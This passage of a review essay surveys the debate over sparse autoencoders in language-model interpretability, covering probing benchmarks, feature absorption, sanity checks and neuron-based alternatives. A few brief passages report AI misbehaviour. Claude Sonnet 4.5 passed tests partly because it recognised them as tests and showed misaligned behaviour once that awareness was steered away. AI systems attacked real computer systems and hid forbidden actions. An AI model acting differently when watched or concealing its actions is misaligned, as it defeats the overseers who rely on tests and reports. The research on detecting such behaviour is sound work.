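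The DeepMind team concluded that if SAEs were a large step forward, convincing cases where they outperform other methods should not be so hard to find. The team's doubts grew because of feature absorption, uninterpretable weak activations, and latents that miss many instances of their concept. They thought SAEs and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never, and they speculated that the field had invested too much in them.

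The strength of this argument depends on how well researchers chose their tasks. The team acknowledged that SAEs may fail because a task suits them badly, or succeed because someone picked a task that suits them. Failures on several kinds of task are harder to explain by the choice of task than a single failure is, but SAEs might still be good for something other than classification, unlearning and steering.

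The team kept SAEs as a tool, and it did not call them useless or tell others to stop working on them. It described Matryoshka SAEs as an "optimistic sign" because a fairly small change to the loss had made substantial progress on absorption and composition. The team wanted future work to focus less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and it thought a good project would find the cause of a known defect, try a remedy and check that the defect had shrunk. It said it might return to SAE research if the core problems eased or if it found an especially promising direction. Meanwhile, it would study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and differences between models.

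### Would a perfect SAE have won?

The update set off an exchange on the social network X. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, defended unsupervised learning (learning without labels) as the only way to learn something new about a model. Nanda replied that people had hoped SAEs would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. The team still considered the search for unknown concepts promising. Nanda said the team's experiment had tested the other two hopes.

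Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, with nothing missing, a sparse probe on those latents might not generalize much better than an ordinary linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That is not a claim about SAEs, and he had never thought the arguments for it were strong. He therefore took the failure as evidence more about the limits of interpretability in general than about SAEs, in a setting where there had been little reason to expect interpretability to help.

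This objection weakens the inference from the sparse probes, and the team had allowed for it in its list of explanations. But it doesn't explain why a linear probe did worse on the rebuilt activations. If the SAEs had missed nothing, they would have rebuilt the activations exactly, and the probe would have done just as well on them. The loss of 0.048 on OOD data is therefore evidence of a defect in these SAEs, although it doesn't show that the defect caused the whole gap.

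Nanda answered that the decision had never depended on the probing experiment alone, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. But if SAEs are built for practical reasons, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with SAE probes that came close. A large gap meant that the SAEs had not captured the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent is not a true concept in the model, but the reason makes no difference to someone choosing a method.

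Marks separated evidence about SAEs in particular from evidence about interpretability as a whole, a distinction that matters to someone deciding whether to repair SAEs. He thought poor reconstruction and muddled latents were reasons to think less of SAEs, while a defeat by a simple method that involves no interpretability was a reason to think the whole field less necessary. He counted linear probes as such a method when people use them only as classifiers and never examine the direction they find. Arthur Conmy, another co-author of the update, partly agreed and had become less optimistic about interpretability more broadly, but still thought SAEs had produced too little for the effort spent on them.

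Marks preferred a different kind of test, in which people read the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. Marks and colleagues had done this in a task much like SAEBench's spurious correlation test. They removed gender-related latents from a classifier that infers professions from short biographies, without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks thought that most of interpretability's value would come from such cases, where developers know what they want to rule out but cannot collect data that isolate it. For instance, it may be hard to build a dataset that distinguishes a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports the listener's.

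Someone asked in reply whether this problem would arise in practice, since developers could put as much effort into building datasets as they now put into interpretability. Marks also conceded that deleting gendered words worked well in the biography task, which made the SAE result less impressive. The disagreement is thus partly about how often good labels will be unavailable. The probing results favour linear probes when such labels are available, but a linear probe can't be trained without them, and the DeepMind experiment offers little guidance for that case.

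### Using SAEs for discovery

The two sides were closer on what SAEs are good for. One forum reply compared them to clustering algorithms, which group data without being told what to look for. These can give a quick first impression, but they often divide the data in awkward places, and a supervised method usually does better once somebody has a hypothesis. Marks agreed, and added that many people had wanted more from SAEs, which they saw as a step towards the complete list of features that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. Marks thought those people had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had always expected that if interpretability was going to be useful, rough and partial versions would be useful already. This is close to the premise behind DeepMind's experiment, so the dispute was mainly over which task to choose.

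DeepMind's team used SAE latents to discover flaws in its own data. When the team looked for the latents that best separated its harmful and harmless prompts, one of the best appeared to respond to question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions, so a probe could have scored well by learning to recognize questions. The team also used the latents to find differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and cleaned up the data before running the main comparison.

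That cleaning also helped the linear probes, so the experiment somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, without reading through the data by hand. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. Because the flaw is in the data and not in the model, researchers can inspect a dataset with an existing SAE for a small model and then use the cleaned data with a larger model.

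Marks reported a comparable result from an auditing game, in which researchers try to uncover a goal that others have trained into a model. SAEs had looked impressive in the game, but searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative. So SAEs can discover things, but it is less certain that they do it better than methods that need fewer resources. Some of those methods also don't need access to the model's internals.

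### Later decisions at DeepMind and Anthropic

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely to working directly on problems that might affect the safety of advanced AI. The team would measure progress with proxy tasks, objective tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal.

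The team cited its own work on SAEs as a cautionary example. It had spent much of 2024 on them, mostly trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and now considered this a serious tactical error. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how useful a somewhat smaller error was. The team had learned much more from probing and unlearning. It now described SAEs as a powerful tool for discovery that had helped researchers find hidden goals, signs of planning, and internal representations of whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. It recommended building a dataset instead when researchers had already identified what they wanted to study.

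An audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrated the preference for simple methods. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did no better than this kind of steering, although researchers had developed them partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

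*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls breaking activations into useful, interpretable parts "clearly an important problem", but objects to using lower reconstruction error as the measure of success. Its authors say near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far out of reach, though they don't rule out that more time and investment could achieve it. They remain interested in SAE research on tasks such as finding evidence that a model is scheming.

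One critic of the new approach argued that important scientific advances rarely begin with a planned use. Newton could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. This argument also challenges the premise of the March experiment, since a method that will matter in ten years may not be useful yet. The team accepted that this might be true and wanted part of the field to keep doing open-ended research. But it thought that researchers already favoured such work too heavily because they enjoy it, and that even curiosity-driven research needs regular checks against reality. The critic's argument is a reason to give SAEs more time, but it does not explain how to tell whether they are succeeding slowly or failing.

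A year later, on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) described Anthropic's own shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks "by decomposing them into interpretable components" and describing how those components interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

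Lindsey's first reasons concern the growing need for interpretability. Developers have to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and use. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less. Anthropic found, for example, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. DeepMind had likewise cited rapid AI progress, along with the interpretability field's successes and failures, as a reason for its broader change in December 2025. It had based its narrower decision in March 2025 to cut back SAE research on the evidence about SAEs themselves.

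Anthropic also continued to support work on SAEs. In June 2026, three researchers described a new variant in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* and said that SAEs had become "a valuable tool".

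## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

Researchers who want to repair SAEs and those who have moved on mostly agree about the defects. They disagree about whether fixing those defects makes SAEs more useful, whether a model has one correct set of features for an SAE to find, and whether the model's own neurons would work better.

### Do better SAEs do better work?

The case for repair depends on the assumption that an SAE with less absorption and composition will also do better on tasks people care about. Someone can accept that the repairs reduce both problems and still favor moving on, if they believe the gains don't extend beyond benchmarks or come too slowly to catch up with simpler methods.

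Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the broadest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma-2-9B. The sparse probes used the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, ranging from a linear probe to a small neural network. Nanda was the senior author, so the results are not independent of the DeepMind team's thinking.

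Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether adding SAE probes to the available methods would improve a practitioner's results. Their comparison imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. This procedure guards against luck, since a researcher who tries enough SAEs will find one that happens to do well on the test set.

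With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance would fall slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit there, but they thought SAEs would help when the data was poor, because a probe restricted to readable latents should have less opportunity to learn spurious patterns. To test this, they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

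Probes trained on sparse autoencoder latents also did worse than linear probes on eight out-of-distribution datasets. One latent seemed to detect mentions of living rooms and had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped some probes a little, but most of the drop in performance remained.

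Several results that first looked good for SAEs weakened when Kantamneni and colleagues improved the competing methods. SAE probes that read only the last token won on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the comparison included linear probes that learn which tokens to attend to. A latent for ungrammatical text also exposed wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and it classified the mislabelled sentences much better than a linear probe did. But its overall accuracy was about the same, and the errors could also be found by checking where the linear probe disagreed with the labels.

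Most of these experiments used SAEs from 2024, so Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight newer designs, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents each. Researchers had introduced most of these designs with evidence of better reconstruction, but newer designs did only slightly better at probing, and the trend was not statistically significant.

This counts against a large benefit from repair, but the comparison may have hidden a smaller one. It evaluated each design at its best L0, whereas Matryoshka SAEs had shown their clearest advantage in sparse probing at low L0. A probe with 16 latents can also compensate for absorption by using the child latents along with the parent. The most direct test of repair would repeat DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment with Matryoshka SAEs in place of the original Gemma Scope ones.

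Probing experiments might not settle the debate. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true features, if someone had them, might give a probe only a mild advantage, which is close to the objection Marks raised against DeepMind's experiment. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs, but that this is different from thinking current SAEs are great. Their results strengthen the case for linear probes when labels are available, but they are weak evidence on whether repaired SAEs are better for exploring a model without labels.

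### Is there one correct set of features?

Researchers who hope to repair SAEs until they return the model's true features have to believe that a set of true features exists and that some training objective would find it. Researchers who only want a better tool don't have to believe either of these things.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that its features can't be broken down further. They tested completeness with eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-latent SAE had nothing similar. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger one. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 had no close match in the smaller one.

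To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The parts were often readable. For example, a latent for the Android operating system split into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time (chance is 20%). The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so large and small SAEs seem to capture much the same information at different levels of detail.

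The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what the latents contain. Even if an SAE can write "Android" as a sparse sum, the language model may not build it that way. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Matryoshka SAEs fit this advice fairly well because they keep several levels of detail in one dictionary.

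Artificial data allow a more direct test, because the true features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match. Every feature was equally common in one dataset, while frequencies in the other ranged from about three in a million to six in a hundred.

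On the second dataset, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Part of the reason is that some features occur much more often than others. Korznikov and colleagues spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 9% of features produce about 59% of all activity, and an SAE can rebuild much of the data while ignoring nearly all the rare features. This doesn't explain the results on the first dataset, where BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in that dataset, so the data contained enough information to find them.

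The features in these datasets are independent, so there are no parent and child concepts for absorption to affect and no obvious way to test a Matryoshka SAE's strength. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also used SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with structured correlations between features. The last two columns below give the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent on that benchmark.

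| Design | Features recovered, uneven frequencies | Similarity at k = 20 | Similarity at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 7–9% | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 7–9% | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 7–9% | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last, which counts against the view that its low absorption rate is progress towards the true features. However, Korznikov and colleagues reused the settings from their simpler experiment, and a better-tuned SAE might do better. TopK's lead may not mean much either, since it did not hold on real activations.

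Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts held at or near their random starting values. If such an SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score isn't good evidence that training found real features. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing test swaps latents between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo, and checks whether the model changes its answer about the city's country but not about its language.

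| What training could change | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Latent directions only slightly | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Latent directions not at all | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder directions not at all | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The directions in the second row are also less random than they sound. Each had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random vector, but in 2,304 dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost any given feature. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a latent could meet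 this rule and still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature.

The probing result is harder to dismiss. Among about 74,000 latents, some will track a concept by chance, and an SAE with random directions came within 0.03 of the trained one's probing score. The sparse probing part of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs now looks weaker. However, Korznikov and colleagues did not include Matryoshka SAEs in this experiment, and they did not use these baselines to test absorption, a separate measure on which Matryoshka SAEs have a low rate. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

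A correct set of features should also stay fairly stable when concepts combine. Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents fired on a noun, then put one to five adjectives before it and checked which of those latents still fired on the noun. In 200 such sequences, typically 20% to 60% of the noun's latents stopped firing, and more stopped firing as they added adjectives. Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, showed broadly the same trend. This suggests that absorption isn't the main cause of the instability and that the repair leaves it largely unchanged.

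The percentages may overstate the losses. In the main experiment, about 80% of the lost latents that had fired at an earlier layer had an input close to zero at the noun, so a small change may have pushed them below their threshold. The language model may also represent a shovel differently when it is yellow, in which case the SAE's output reflects a real change. Experiments on real models can't easily show whether an SAE is missing a fixed set of features or the model has no such set. The artificial data show that SAEs can miss the set even when it exists.

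### Are neurons a better unit?

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed uninterpretable. That reason still holds only if neurons really are uninterpretable, or if SAE latents are enough of an improvement to justify the training and the reconstruction error. Several results from 2026 challenge both claims.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features for tracing circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behaviour. They used four simple grammar tasks in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived. They also replaced the units inside the circuit to see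 whether the preference disappeared.

Earlier comparisons had found neurons much less sparse than SAE latents, which Arora and colleagues attribute to two choices. The first was to use the MLP layer's output, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations together. Using the activations before mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was to use a less accurate method of estimating each unit's influence. A more accurate method closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on the same layers, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

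To test whether a small circuit is also readable, Arora and colleagues examined how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 such questions. However, they chose the 23 by hand, and they concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

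Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a much broader claim in October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata had helped find one of the standard examples of superposition, an image-recognition circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The superposition account requires a later part of the network to recover the car from that combination, but on re-examination, nothing did.

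Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many responses that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. A loose enough definition of "related" could make almost any neuron fit these categories.

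The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks ("experts"). Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and another model used them to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison. The descriptions work less well for weak activations, which were also a problem for SAE latents.

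A reply on 28 November questioned whether the sparsity holds in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts, though by a factor of only 1.4 in one of them.

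The Gemma figure works out to about 4,600 neurons per layer in the largest model, whereas SAEs typically use tens or hundreds of latents. The counts aren't strictly comparable, since SAEs that sparse also lose more information, but they suggest that a full account of one token in terms of neurons would be very long. The reply also found that Goodfire's test had left one always-active expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to 18%, or to 12% with a better method of choosing which neurons to keep. These results don't show whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

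*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by two researchers at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output rather than which inputs activate them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Some neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts may therefore have a simple effect on the output.

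Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by a Claude agent or a simple similarity search generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had found much the same for SAE latents. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and using them does not require training a dictionary first.

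These findings weaken the original reason for using SAEs more than they weaken SAEs themselves. Neurons have no reconstruction error, and an SAE's training objective can't distort them. But they exist only in the MLP layers, while many of the SAEs in this debate describe the running total that passes between layers. Arora and colleagues also used standard SAEs rather than Matryoshka ones, so their comparison doesn't show how neurons would fare against the best repair. They recommend comparing any new kind of dictionary with neurons, a test that most earlier circuit research left out.

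Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are a different kind of replacement for sparse autoencoders. One model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Because the explanation is text, the method doesn't require finding the correct fixed list of units.
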